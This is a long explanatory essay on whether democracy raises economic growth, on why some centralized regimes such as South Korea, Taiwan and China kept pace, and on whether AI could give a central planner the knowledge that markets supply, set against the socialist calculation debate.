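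The latest review, *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited* (Iwasaki, 2026), used 1,841 estimates from 98 studies published since 2000. Because the studies measure democracy in different units, Iwasaki converted each estimate into a partial correlation. This measures, from -1 to 1, how closely democracy and growth move together after adjusting for a study's other variables. Two ways of averaging the correlations gave 0.019 and 0.033. Iwasaki found signs that journals favor some results over others, but several corrections for this still left a positive association.

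These small correlations are compatible with a meaningful long-run gain because income changes from year to year for many other reasons. The usual conversion to a partial correlation divides an estimate's t-statistic, t, by the square root of t² plus the degrees of freedom. In the main regression of Acemoglu and colleagues, t is about 3.5 with 6,336 observations, so the partial correlation is only about 0.04. The average result in the literature is therefore weaker than theirs, but not vastly weaker.

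### Hybrid regimes

A yes-or-no coding of democracy has to count hybrid regimes as either democracies or nondemocracies. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) gave hybrids their own category and extended the data to 2024. They combined ratings from Polity, V-Dem and Freedom House, and counted a country as a full democracy only if it did well on all three. By their coding, 48 percent of the nondemocratic observations and 31 percent of the democratic ones in Acemoglu and colleagues' data were hybrids.

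In the preferred regression, democracies were 24 percent richer than hybrids in the long run, and autocracies were 18 percent richer. The gap is only about 6 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 9 or 10 points, so the regression doesn't show whether democracies or autocracies do better.

This casts doubt on the idea that more democracy always means more income. Some of the 20 percent gain in the earlier study may come from hybrid regimes becoming full democracies. A country that leaves autocracy may also become poorer before it becomes richer. Campos and colleagues counted 433 regime changes, and only seven went directly from autocracy to full democracy. Hybrid regimes lasted almost 15 years on average, too long for the disruption of a transition alone to explain the loss of income.

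Countries that left autocracy and reached full democracy within five years did well economically afterwards, while those that stalled did badly. But this comparison groups countries by what happened after they left autocracy, and a strong economy may have helped some of them reach full democracy. Campos and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem when they warn of possible bias.

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) offers an explanation for why the middle might be worst. It starts with a selfish autocrat who can tax at will. Even this ruler has a reason to limit taxes, because very high rates discourage work and eventually reduce revenue. The ruler also gains from roads and courts that make the country more productive. If taxes take half of all output, the ruler receives 50 cents of each extra dollar produced, and so will keep spending on public goods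 until the last dollar spent adds only two dollars to output.

A ruling majority has a larger stake in the economy than an autocrat does because its members also earn a living in it. Suppose the majority earns 60 percent of the income left after tax, and the tax rate is 30 percent. It then receives 72 cents of each extra dollar of output, with 30 cents coming from tax and 42 cents (60 percent of the remaining 70) from earnings. It will therefore spend on public goods until the last dollar spent adds about $1.39 to output. It will also tax less than the autocrat, since it loses more when taxes reduce output.

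Now suppose that several factions share power and each captures 10 percent of output. A faction gains from a public project only if each dollar it spends adds more than ten dollars to output. When it takes a bribe or protects a monopoly, it keeps the whole gain and bears only a tenth of the damage. Campos and colleagues argue that hybrid regimes often work like this, because rival elites can all extract wealth, voters are too weak to stop them, and no elite has a large enough stake in the economy to restrain the others.

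On this account, spreading power helps when those who hold it answer to a broad part of the population, but spreading it among a few narrow groups can be worse than leaving it with one ruler. The case for autocracy also depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power, because a ruler who expects to fall soon has little reason to protect the future tax base. Personalist autocracies also tend to perform worse than institutionalized ones.

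The evidence that hybrids do worse than democracies is firmer than the evidence that they do worse than autocracies. When Campos and colleagues corrected for a bias that comes from combining country effects with past income, democracy's advantage over hybrids was 19 percent, while autocracy's fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The U shape also loses significance when they use V-Dem's continuous score instead of three categories. The long-run figures assume that a regime is permanent, but the average autocracy lasted 17 years and the average democracy 23.

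### A negative result for this century

China's growth after 2000 persuaded many people that democracy had become a handicap. *The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) found support for this view in data on 164 countries from 2001 to 2019. Countries one standard deviation higher on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly. The paper found no negative relationship in the 1980s or 1990s.

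To test whether democracy caused the slower growth, Narita and Sudo used five historical instruments: settler mortality, population density in the 1500s, British legal origin, the share of people who speak a major Western European language, and which crops and minerals a country produces. The median estimate was that democracy lowered annual growth by 2 percentage points, apparently through lower investment and trade. They admit that each instrument is flawed, but argue that the flaws should push the results in different directions. If so, the flaws are less likely to explain why the five estimates agree.

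The instruments may share a flaw, however, because they all partly reflect where Western European people and institutions spread, and many of those places were already rich by 2000. Poor countries then began catching up with rich ones, which could make democracy look harmful under every instrument. Narita and Sudo report that adjusting for initial income changes little, but a single measure of income may not capture everything that lets a poor country grow fast. They also measure growth in total GDP, so a country with a fast-growing population can score well even if the average person gains little.

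The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart on the index, so the result implies that American-style democracy would have lowered China's growth by about 6 percentage points a year for 19 years, which is most of its growth. By contrast, when Campos and colleagues applied the older yes-or-no coding to data through 2024, they still found that income rose after democratization. Their data begin in 1960, so they do not rule out a weaker effect since 2000. But they compare countries with their own past, which is better evidence about the effect of changing regime than comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

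### Do autocracies overstate their growth?

These studies all rely mostly on GDP figures that governments publish, and autocrats can pressure statisticians and silence critics more easily than democratic leaders can. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked the figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Economic growth usually makes a country brighter, and a government can't easily fake that.

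Martínez compared changes in nighttime light and reported GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. If all governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported GDP under any regime. Instead, it went with a larger increase in more autocratic countries. The results suggest that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 3.7 percent would be reported as 5 percent.

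The pattern remained after adjusting for many differences in economic structure. Such differences could also have produced it, for example if autocracies rely more on mining and so produce less light per dollar. The overstatement also showed up mainly in countries above the income limit for cheap World Bank loans. Very poor countries have less incentive to exaggerate, because they can lose access to those loans if they appear too rich.

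Exaggeration of this size could explain part of the negative result since 2000. It would add 1.3 points to the growth of an autocracy that reports 5 percent, compared with the 1.7-point difference that Narita and Sudo found. It would also make the gains from democratization look too small by inflating growth under autocracy.

Exaggerated growth figures do not explain the poor results of hybrid regimes. Campos and colleagues repeated their comparison using night lights from 1992 to 2018, and hybrids were still darker than both democracies and autocracies. In the version with the most detailed adjustment for region and initial regime, autocracies had the largest advantage. Governments that face unfair but real elections may have an even stronger motive to exaggerate growth than secure autocrats. The night-lights test compares different countries, though, and does not follow each country through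 a change of regime.

### Favorable treatment by powerful democracies

Democracies may also grow faster because the United States and its allies treat them better. Since 1993, the European Union has required candidate members to have stable democratic institutions, and members gain access to a large market and development funds. American law restricts aid to governments that take power in a military coup. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden changes in the balance between great powers set off waves of regime change, partly because the winners reward countries that adopt their system.

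This complicates the regional-wave method. If the Soviet defeat both spread democracy and opened Western markets to a whole region, incomes can rise with the wave even if elections have no effect. If market access instead depends on a country's own regime, democratization does raise its income, but the gain depends on who holds power abroad. A dominant autocracy could offer similar access to other autocracies.

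Better access to markets might explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for past trade, the long-run effect of democracy fell from 21 to 15 percent. When they adjusted for foreign financial flows, it was 24 percent. Even the fall to 15 percent could reflect democratic governments choosing to open their economies.

The United States has also often favored autocracies. Portugal received Marshall Plan aid under a dictatorship. South Korea and Taiwan had American protection and access to American buyers long before they held free presidential elections. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and over the next two decades China grew faster than almost any democracy. Friendly treatment clearly helps growth, but it has depended on strategic interests at least as much as on regime type.

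### How large is the effect?

The evidence best supports an average gain of about 10 to 20 percent in income per person after roughly 25 years of democracy. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the larger estimates depend more on a few countries and on the assumption that democracy has the same effect everywhere. Overstated growth figures in autocracies are a reason not to lower the estimate further. Spread over 25 years, the gain adds 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

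Some countries gain much more than this and others gain nothing. The benefit seems most reliable when a country moves from a hybrid regime to full democracy. It is less certain whether a full democracy grows faster than a stable autocracy, because the direct comparison gives a small difference with a wide margin of error.

A gain of this size is too small to explain why some countries are ten or thirty times as rich as others, or to decide every contest between two countries. An autocracy whose policies add two percentage points to its yearly growth for ten years becomes 22 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, slightly more than the top of the range for democracy.

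## Which centralized systems have kept up, and why?

Some autocracies have grown fast for much longer than ten years. Between 1966 and 1990, income per person rose by nearly 7 percent a year in South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, mostly without free elections. China's income per person later grew at least as fast.

### The case for centralized rule

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation of why a selfish ruler might make a country richer. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts with Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China. Feng taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A "stationary bandit" controls a territory and can collect every year, so he gains by keeping other thieves out. He also has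 reasons to limit taxes and pay for public goods, which McGuire and Olson later set out.

The longer a ruler expects to stay in power, the more he gains by taxing property instead of seizing it. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and yields $8 million a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to stay for 20 years will collect $160 million by leaving the factory alone. One who expects to fall in five years will collect only $40 million, and does better by seizing it. Olson concluded that dictatorships will seldom perform well for more than a generation, because they rarely have a reliable way to choose the next ruler.

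The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objected that rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximizers. Olson partly allowed for this, since he thought autocrats' appetite for military power, prestige and territory harmed their subjects more than their palaces did. But a ruler who cares more about those things than about revenue may accept great economic damage to get them.

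*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) reviews several other arguments for centralized rule that start from the weaknesses of democracy. In one, organized industries can lobby elected politicians for tariffs that make everyone else poorer, while an autocrat may be able to ignore the lobbying. Taiwan's land reform in the early 1950s fits this argument. The Nationalist government had recently arrived from the mainland and owed little to Taiwanese landlords, so it could force them to sell land to their tenants. But many autocrats depend on landlords or favored firms, and Rizio and Skali call it a "relatively heroic" assumption that an autocrat will resist lobbying.

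An autocrat may also find it easier to invest for the long term. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that a poor country has to hold down consumption to pay for investment, which makes voters unhappy. This is plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that investment usually rose after countries democratized.

A centralized system can have any of these advantages even if its ruler can be removed. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Besley and Kudamatsu in which autocracies perform well when the ruling group can replace a bad leader without losing power itself. The leader then has to deliver results to keep the job. That pressure disappears if the leader becomes too entrenched to remove, or if the group fears that replacing the leader would let its rivals take power.

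### The personalist penalty

This model predicts that autocracies with strong parties or councils should outperform those that depend on one person. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025, revised 2026) tested this prediction in *The Personalist Penalty* with data from 1960 to 2010. They used the same kind of regression as Acemoglu and colleagues, but separated personalist autocracies, such as Mobutu's Zaire, from institutionalized ones, such as Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), where presidents left office after a single six-year term.

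Before any adjustment, average yearly growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. A country that grew one percentage point faster each year would be 64 percent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

The regression results are less uniform. Blattman and colleagues tried eight codings of autocracy, six measures of personalism and eight series of income data. Autocracies did significantly worse than democracies under five of the eight codings. Under two of the six measures of personalism, income was clearly lower, by about 0.9 to 1.1 percent, in the first year of a personalist autocracy than in an institutionalized one. One of these measures tracks how far a leader has consolidated power, for example by holding several offices or escaping control by a party. The other counts the branches of government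 that can veto a change of policy. The remaining four measures showed no significant difference in the main regressions. But whenever personalist autocracies did significantly worse than institutionalized ones, they also did significantly worse than democracies, and the institutionalized ones did not.

The measures give different results partly because personalism is hard to observe. Correlations between them range from 0.12 to 0.46, and only some classify Mao's China as personalist. The political scientist Joan Timoneda has found that only the most personalist regimes do worse, so the results may also depend on where each measure sets the threshold for personalism.

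The results also don't rule out a meaningful growth advantage for either democracies or institutionalized autocracies. In the first of the main regressions, the estimated difference in first-year income is 0.03 percent, with a standard error of 0.345. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 percent in favor of democracy to 0.7 percent in favor of institutionalized autocracy. The 0.6 percent figure is about four-fifths of the effect that Acemoglu and colleagues found for democracy as a whole.

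Investors seem to be more cautious under personal rule. By the measure of consolidated power, private investment was more than 4 percent lower in personalist autocracies than in institutionalized ones, while public investment was about the same. Riots were also 9 percentage points more likely in a given year in the personalist autocracies. By the measure of veto players, the two groups differed instead in schooling, child mortality and civil war. In a 2025 UChicago Harris article, Gehlbach attributes the overall pattern to rulers' ability to make credible commitments, which North and Weingast thought England's kings gained in 1688.

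Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found related patterns in data going back to 1789. Single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, and autocracies with stronger party organizations also grew faster. Growth was no faster in those with stronger legislatures or larger coalitions of supporters. Ruling parties may therefore matter more for growth than parliaments do in autocracies, perhaps because a party often controls the leader's career while a parliament only approves decisions already made.

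This evidence only partly supports centralized rule. A ruling party that no outsider can overrule is centralized, but its leaders may still check and replace one another. Most autocracies that keep up with democracies seem to share some power within a small elite.

### Leaders who died in office

A country with few checks on its leader might still do very well if the leader is good. Economic conditions affect when most leaders leave office, which makes it hard to measure how much individual leaders matter. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore looks at 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

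For each leader, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after it. The successor could be better or worse, so they did not expect growth to rise or fall on average, and it didn't. Instead they tested whether growth changed by more than it normally does in the same country. The variance of these changes was 1.312 times as large as chance alone would produce. From this ratio, J, they estimated how much a leader matters:

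θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the typical size of yearly swings in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year window. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. It implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5, percentage points to yearly growth.

Jones and Olken found that the deaths of autocrats had an estimated effect of 2.1 percentage points on economic growth, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. They also found strong effects in autocracies without political parties and none in autocracies with them. This suggests that a party limits both the damage a bad leader can do and the benefit of having a good one.

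If individual autocrats matter this much, growth should vary more under autocracy than under democracy, and Knutsen confirmed that it does, both between countries and over time. This makes lists of the fastest-growing countries misleading. Suppose democracies and autocracies both grow by 2 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points for democracies and 4 for autocracies. If growth rates follow a bell curve, about one autocracy in 15 will grow faster than 8 percent, compared with one democracy in 740. Autocracies would dominate the lists of the fastest-growing and slowest-growing countries equally, even though their average growth was the same as that of democracies. People living under an autocrat usually cannot choose which outcome they get.

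Later work casts doubt on how much of this variation comes from the leaders. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) reports that a re-analysis of the leader deaths with a newer edition of the same income data reversed the result, with democratic leaders mattering and autocrats not. The original finding was based on only 57 deaths, so this reversal is a serious problem for it.

*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth, using a method that education researchers use to judge teachers from noisy test scores. The method adjusts a leader's growth record for regional trends and for growth under the country's other leaders, then shrinks it toward the average to allow for luck. Only about 45 of 650 leaders had an effect distinguishable from zero. Assuming that every leader had no effect gave more accurate estimates than using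 average growth during the leader's time in office. The journal version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), found that leaders of nondemocracies were not much more likely to stand out than leaders of democracies.

Rizio and Skali tested whether good autocrats are more common than expected by chance. They estimated growth under each leader in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, and counted an autocrat as growth-positive if growth was significantly above the world average. Chance alone would put 2.5 percent of autocrats in this group, and the actual share was 3.3 percent, not significantly more. But 6.8 percent were growth-negative, far more than expected by chance. Growth slowed after the growth-negative autocrats took power, but it did not speed up after the growth-positive ones did, which suggests that many of the growth-positive autocrats inherited a boom.

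The imbalance may not be entirely the leaders' fault. Autocracies in these data grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than average, and anything that slows a whole country's growth makes its leaders more likely to fall in the negative group. Wars and state collapses can also lower incomes by more than good policy can raise them. Growth is so noisy that a few excellent autocrats could easily go undetected. Still, if benevolent autocrats were common, a search of 150 years of data should have found more of them.

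### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had the most centralized large economy of the twentieth century, and for several decades it grew quickly. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person roughly quadrupled between 1928, when the first Five-Year Plan began, and 1970, growing about 3.4 percent a year despite the German invasion. Another economic historian, Robert Allen, argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that few other poor countries did as well over this period. But millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933 after the state forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain.

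A standard way to break down growth shows how the planners achieved it:

growth in output = α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × growth in labor + growth in productivity

Here α is capital's share of income, often about a third. Planners could raise the first two terms by command. They held down consumption to build steel mills and power stations, and moved millions of peasants and women into industrial work. But a country can move its peasants into factories only once, and each additional machine adds less when there are no new workers to operate it.

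Soviet growth in income per person fell to about 1 percent a year between 1973 and 1989. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that from 1960 to 1989 the Soviet Union had the worst growth in the world for its levels of investment and education. It relied on adding capital no more than Japan or South Korea did, but its returns on new capital fell much faster. They attributed this to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines in the Soviet economy.

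Planning itself may have caused some of that difficulty. Planners lacked much of the local knowledge about where new equipment would be most useful. Managers also had a reason to hide what their factories could do, because a factory that beat its target usually got a higher one the next year. Allen puts more weight on specific mistakes after 1970, such as spending heavily on old factories and on Siberian oil and gas. The two explanations fit together, because in a market economy owners who made such investments would have lost money and had to stop.

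The Soviet decline also limits what we can conclude from the personalist penalty. After Stalin died in 1953, senior party officials regained some power over the party's leader, and they removed Khrushchev in 1964. Blattman and colleagues describe the post-Stalin system as relatively institutionalized. These checks may have prevented another Great Terror, but the country still stagnated.

### Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan

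In 1994 the economist Paul Krugman compared Singapore to Stalin's Soviet Union because growth in both seemed to come almost entirely from more capital and labor. In Singapore, the employed share of the population rose from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990, and investment rose from about 11 percent of output to around 40 percent. Krugman relied on calculations that Alwyn Young later published in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). Young estimated that productivity grew by only 0.2 percent a year in Singapore, compared with 1.7 percent in South Korea and 2.1 percent in Taiwan.

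Yet Singapore's income per person has more than doubled since 1990, and the country is now one of the richest in the world. Young may have underestimated its productivity growth. If Singapore had grown only by adding capital, returns on capital should have fallen sharply, but Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, found that they had not. His estimate of productivity growth was more than two percentage points a year higher than Young's.

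All three governments intervened heavily, but they left most production to firms that had to sell abroad. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee's government controlled the banks and gave cheap loans to firms that met export targets. Foreign customers could refuse bad products, so exports gave his officials a test of firms' performance that Soviet planners mostly lacked. Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* found that the heavy industries Park favored from 1973 grew faster than other industries and kept their lead after the program ended in 1979. This is good evidence that a determined government can build new industries, though it doesn't show that the government has to be authoritarian.

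The rulers of all three places also had unusually strong reasons to want broad growth. South Korea and Taiwan faced communist rivals that claimed their territory, and Singapore was a small new state with almost no natural resources. None could rely on oil or mineral revenue, so all three needed productive workers and reliable soldiers.

Authoritarian rule in the same region often went badly, which is easy to miss when studying only the successful cases. By Maddison's estimates, the Philippines was slightly richer than South Korea in 1960. Ferdinand Marcos took office in the Philippines in 1965 and ruled as a dictator from 1972. By the time he lost power in 1986, South Korea was about three times as rich.

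South Korea and Taiwan also show that a fast-growing autocracy can democratize without wrecking its economy. South Korea's income per person more than quadrupled between 1987, when competitive presidential elections returned, and 2023. Taiwan ended martial law in 1987, held its first direct presidential election in 1996 and went on to dominate the manufacture of advanced computer chips. Growth slowed in both, as it usually does when countries catch up with the richest. *What Happens to Economic Growth When High-Growth Autocracies Become Democracies?* (2016) notes that growth collapses after some such transitions and continues after others, for reasons that researchers do not understand well.

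### Is China centralized?

China is the most important case because of its size, but it is only partly centralized. In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011), the economist Chenggang Xu calls its system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism." No region can overrule the Communist Party's leaders, who appoint and dismiss provincial governors. But regional governments run most of the state-controlled economy, and local governments have accounted for more than 80 percent of public spending in recent years.

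Xu and the economist Yingyi Qian had earlier compared China to a company with separate regional divisions. Each Soviet ministry ran one industry nationwide, so a failed experiment in steel could disrupt factories everywhere. A Chinese province had its own farms, factories and suppliers, so it could try something new with less risk to other provinces. The central government could then copy what worked.

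In 1978 a group of farmers in Xiaogang, a village in China's Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's land among their families. Provincial leaders tolerated such arrangements, other provinces copied them, and by 1984 nearly all farm households worked their own plots. The grain harvest rose by about a third in those six years. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin, 1992) attributed about half of the growth in farm output to the switch to household farming. From 1980, special economic zones such as Shenzhen gave foreign investors similar freedom, which the government later extended to more of the coast.

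Xu argues that the party made regions compete by promoting officials whose economies grew. The evidence on promotions is mixed. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, found that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found that faster growth did not bring higher party rank, and gave more weight to factional ties. The central government also learned less from its policy experiments than it could have. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, found that more than 80 percent of the experiments favored richer places, where ambitious officials spent extra money to make them succeed.

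Regional decentralization alone cannot explain China's success, because Mao also gave the provinces a large role. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, provincial leaders competed to report impossibly large harvests, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. According to Jones and Olken, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent from his death to the end of their data in 2000. By then private firms and foreign investors could make many of their own decisions, and senior party leaders had more protection from the top leader. China's fast growth came after it had spread economic power much more widely, while the party kept its monopoly on politics.

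Xi Jinping has since reversed some of the political changes. China abolished term limits for its president in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. Official GDP growth fell from 10.6 percent in 2010 to 5 percent in 2024, and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that growth in 2024 was no more than 2.8 percent.

Nearly half of the decline in China's official growth rate had happened by the end of 2012, when Xi had only just become party leader, so his personal rule cannot explain all of it. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) found that periods of growth above 6 percent typically last about nine years, so China was long overdue for a slowdown. Its working-age population has also been shrinking, and a huge property boom ended in 2021.

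Private investment is a better place to look for economic harm from personal rule, since Blattman and colleagues found that it falls under personal rule while public investment does not. Officially, private investment in China shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024. But excluding real estate, it grew 6 percent in 2024, so the property crash explains most of the weakness. Signs of risk are clearer in particular industries. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of a large private industry within months. Other private firms, including makers of electric cars, batteries and AI models, have continued to do well.

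A penalty as large as Blattman and colleagues estimate, about 1 percent of income in the first year, would be nearly impossible to detect among these other changes. The greater danger may be an uncertain succession, as Olson described. The party's earlier rules on retirement and term limits gave China two fairly orderly changes of leader, in 2002 and 2012. Xi turned 73 in 2026, and those rules no longer determine when he will leave or who will replace him.

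## Could AI give a central planner the knowledge that markets use?

Soviet planners knew too little about the economy they ran, and their factory managers had reasons to withhold information from them. AI systems can now read millions of records and forecast demand in detail, so a planner with good enough AI might be able to do what markets do. Economists have argued about a similar idea since 1920, in the socialist calculation debate.

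### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods. If they swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials could see how much people valued one relative to the other. But the state would own all the machines and raw materials, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

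Suppose planners are considering a new railway, which would use up iron, coal and labor now and make transport cheaper later. A private company can compare the costs and savings in money. The planners could list the tons of material and hours of labor, but without prices they could not tell whether the savings would justify the resources used. Mises made an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changed, because it could keep using the methods it had inherited from the market.

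The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known answer in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He proposed that a planning board set the prices of capital goods by trial and error. The board could start with any prices, then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus. State managers would treat these prices as given. Repeated adjustments would bring supply and demand into balance without private owners.

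In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that this kind of answer assumes away the main difficulty, which is that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. Experts may be able to collect scientific knowledge, but a planner also needs local knowledge. A shipper knows which freighters are sailing half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics leave out most of this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions, and that prices give them the little they need to know about the rest of the economy.

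Hayek's example was a shortage of tin, and some made-up numbers show how it works. Five manufacturers each use 20 tons of tin a month, the mines supply 100 tons, and the price is $20,000 a ton. Each manufacturer has a price above which it would stop using tin:

| Manufacturer | Highest price it would pay per ton |
|---|---|
| Solder | $60,000 |
| Bearings | $50,000 |
| Food cans | $40,000 |
| Organ pipes | $30,000 |
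| Toys | $25,000 |

A mine floods, and supply falls to 80 tons. The manufacturers bid against one another until the price passes $25,000, when the toy maker switches to plastic and the other four have enough. The toy maker does not need to know about the flood, or that replacing tin costs it less than it would cost the others. The same thing would happen if, instead of the flood, a new factory had started buying 20 tons.

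A planner who tried to find those 20 tons by asking the manufacturers would have a harder time, because all five would have a reason to call their own need the most urgent and would face no penalty for exaggerating. In the market, a manufacturer that exaggerates its need has to pay for the tin.

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two accounts of this debate. After the Second World War, many economists thought Lange had won, because planners could in principle find the same prices as a market. In the 1980s, other scholars argued that Lange had asked how to balance an economy with fixed tastes and techniques, while Mises and Hayek had asked how an economy keeps up with constant change.

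Lange came to think that computers had settled the matter. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age." But he conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales.

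A central planner has to do four things: compute an allocation, gather existing data, draw out knowledge that people cannot or will not report, and discover what nobody knows yet. In his reply, Lange treated planning as a problem of calculation, which is only the first of these. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

### Computing an allocation

Soviet planners mostly used hand-calculated balance sheets to match supplies to needs. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a blog post based on books about Soviet planning, calls the result "kind of a trainwreck." More steel required more coal, which required more rail cars, which required more steel, and planners rarely had time to work through all the effects of a change.

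The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed a better method, linear programming, in 1939. It chooses the quantity of every product, y, in order to:

maximize v · y, subject to C y ≤ x

Here v is the value of a unit of each product, C is how much of each input every product needs, and x is the stock of inputs. The solution also gives each input a "shadow price," the extra value that one more unit of it would add. This partly answers Mises, because planners could use shadow prices to compare the railway's iron with its labor. But they would first need to know v, C and x.

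The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the size of the calculation in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat them as separate goods. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion variables. The time that the best methods of 2012 were guaranteed to need grew with the number of variables to the power of 3.5:

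1,000^3.5 ≈ 32 billion seconds ≈ 1,000 years

Cottrell and Cockshott argued that the computers of 1993 were already good enough for central planning. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) replied that Cockshott's fast algorithm only added up the resources for a plan someone had already chosen. The hard part is deciding what to make and which method to use.

The thousand-year estimate is now out of date. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solutions to linear programs with up to 13.6 billion variables, using clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies also use to train AI. Shalizi's formula describes interior-point methods. *D-PDLP* (2026) explains that these methods depend on a step that is hard to divide among many processors. Newer solvers such as Google's *PDLP* (2025) mostly multiply a large table of numbers by a list of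 numbers repeatedly, which is work that many processors can share.

A national plan would still be harder than these test problems. The largest has only about three nonzero coefficients per variable, while many real products need dozens of inputs. A plan that also covers delivery dates has many times more variables. Linear programming also assumes that cost rises in proportion to output, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much with one passenger as with a hundred. Shalizi points out that no general method can efficiently solve large problems with fixed costs like these.

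But fixed costs also keep real markets from reaching the best outcome, and a planner only has to match real markets. Goldstein and Salib note that a planner cannot make anyone better off than an ideal market does without making someone else worse off. That theorem assumes no monopolies, pollution or other market failures, so it doesn't rule out a planner improving on real markets.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that, within its formal system, no algorithm can decide for every possible economy whether some allocation would achieve a given goal. Faster computers cannot remove this limit, but a planner has only one economy to run and can settle for a good plan. The claim that the calculation is too large is now probably the weakest argument against central planning.

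### Gathering the data that exist

A solver needs good data, and Soviet data were poor. One researcher in the 1970s complained that he spent 90 percent of his time cleaning them. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network to help manage the economy. The government balked at the price, which Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* (2026) puts at more than $1 trillion in today's money.

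Large companies now collect data on a scale that Glushkov proposed but never achieved. Amazon, for example, can locate nearly every item in its warehouses at any moment. *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) summarizes an argument from Phillips and Rozworski's book *The People's Republic of Walmart* that the Soviet Union failed because it lacked the computing power that lets Walmart and Amazon plan.

AI also weakens Hayek's point about statistics. Planners relied on totals and averages because no office could read millions of records. AI systems can work from the records themselves, including photographs and repair notes. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that cameras, sensors and language models can turn some unspoken know-how into data.

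Amazon's success does not show that one organization could plan a whole economy, because Amazon buys trucks and warehouses at market prices and its customers can shop elsewhere. Mises made the same point in 1920 about state-owned firms, which could calculate because they had market prices around them and private firms to copy. If one planner owned Amazon's suppliers and rivals too, those prices would disappear. Shadow prices could replace them only if people truthfully told the planner what they could make and what they needed.

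### Knowledge people won't or can't report

Goldstein and Salib distinguish aggregating information (combining what people have already revealed) from eliciting it (getting people to reveal it). They accept that computers help aggregate information but doubt that AI could replace markets for eliciting it.

Soviet managers had good reasons to hide what they knew, as do officials who keep bad news from a ruler. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year and its manager reports 100. A faster computer will then find the best plan based on 20 fewer tractors than the factory could make.

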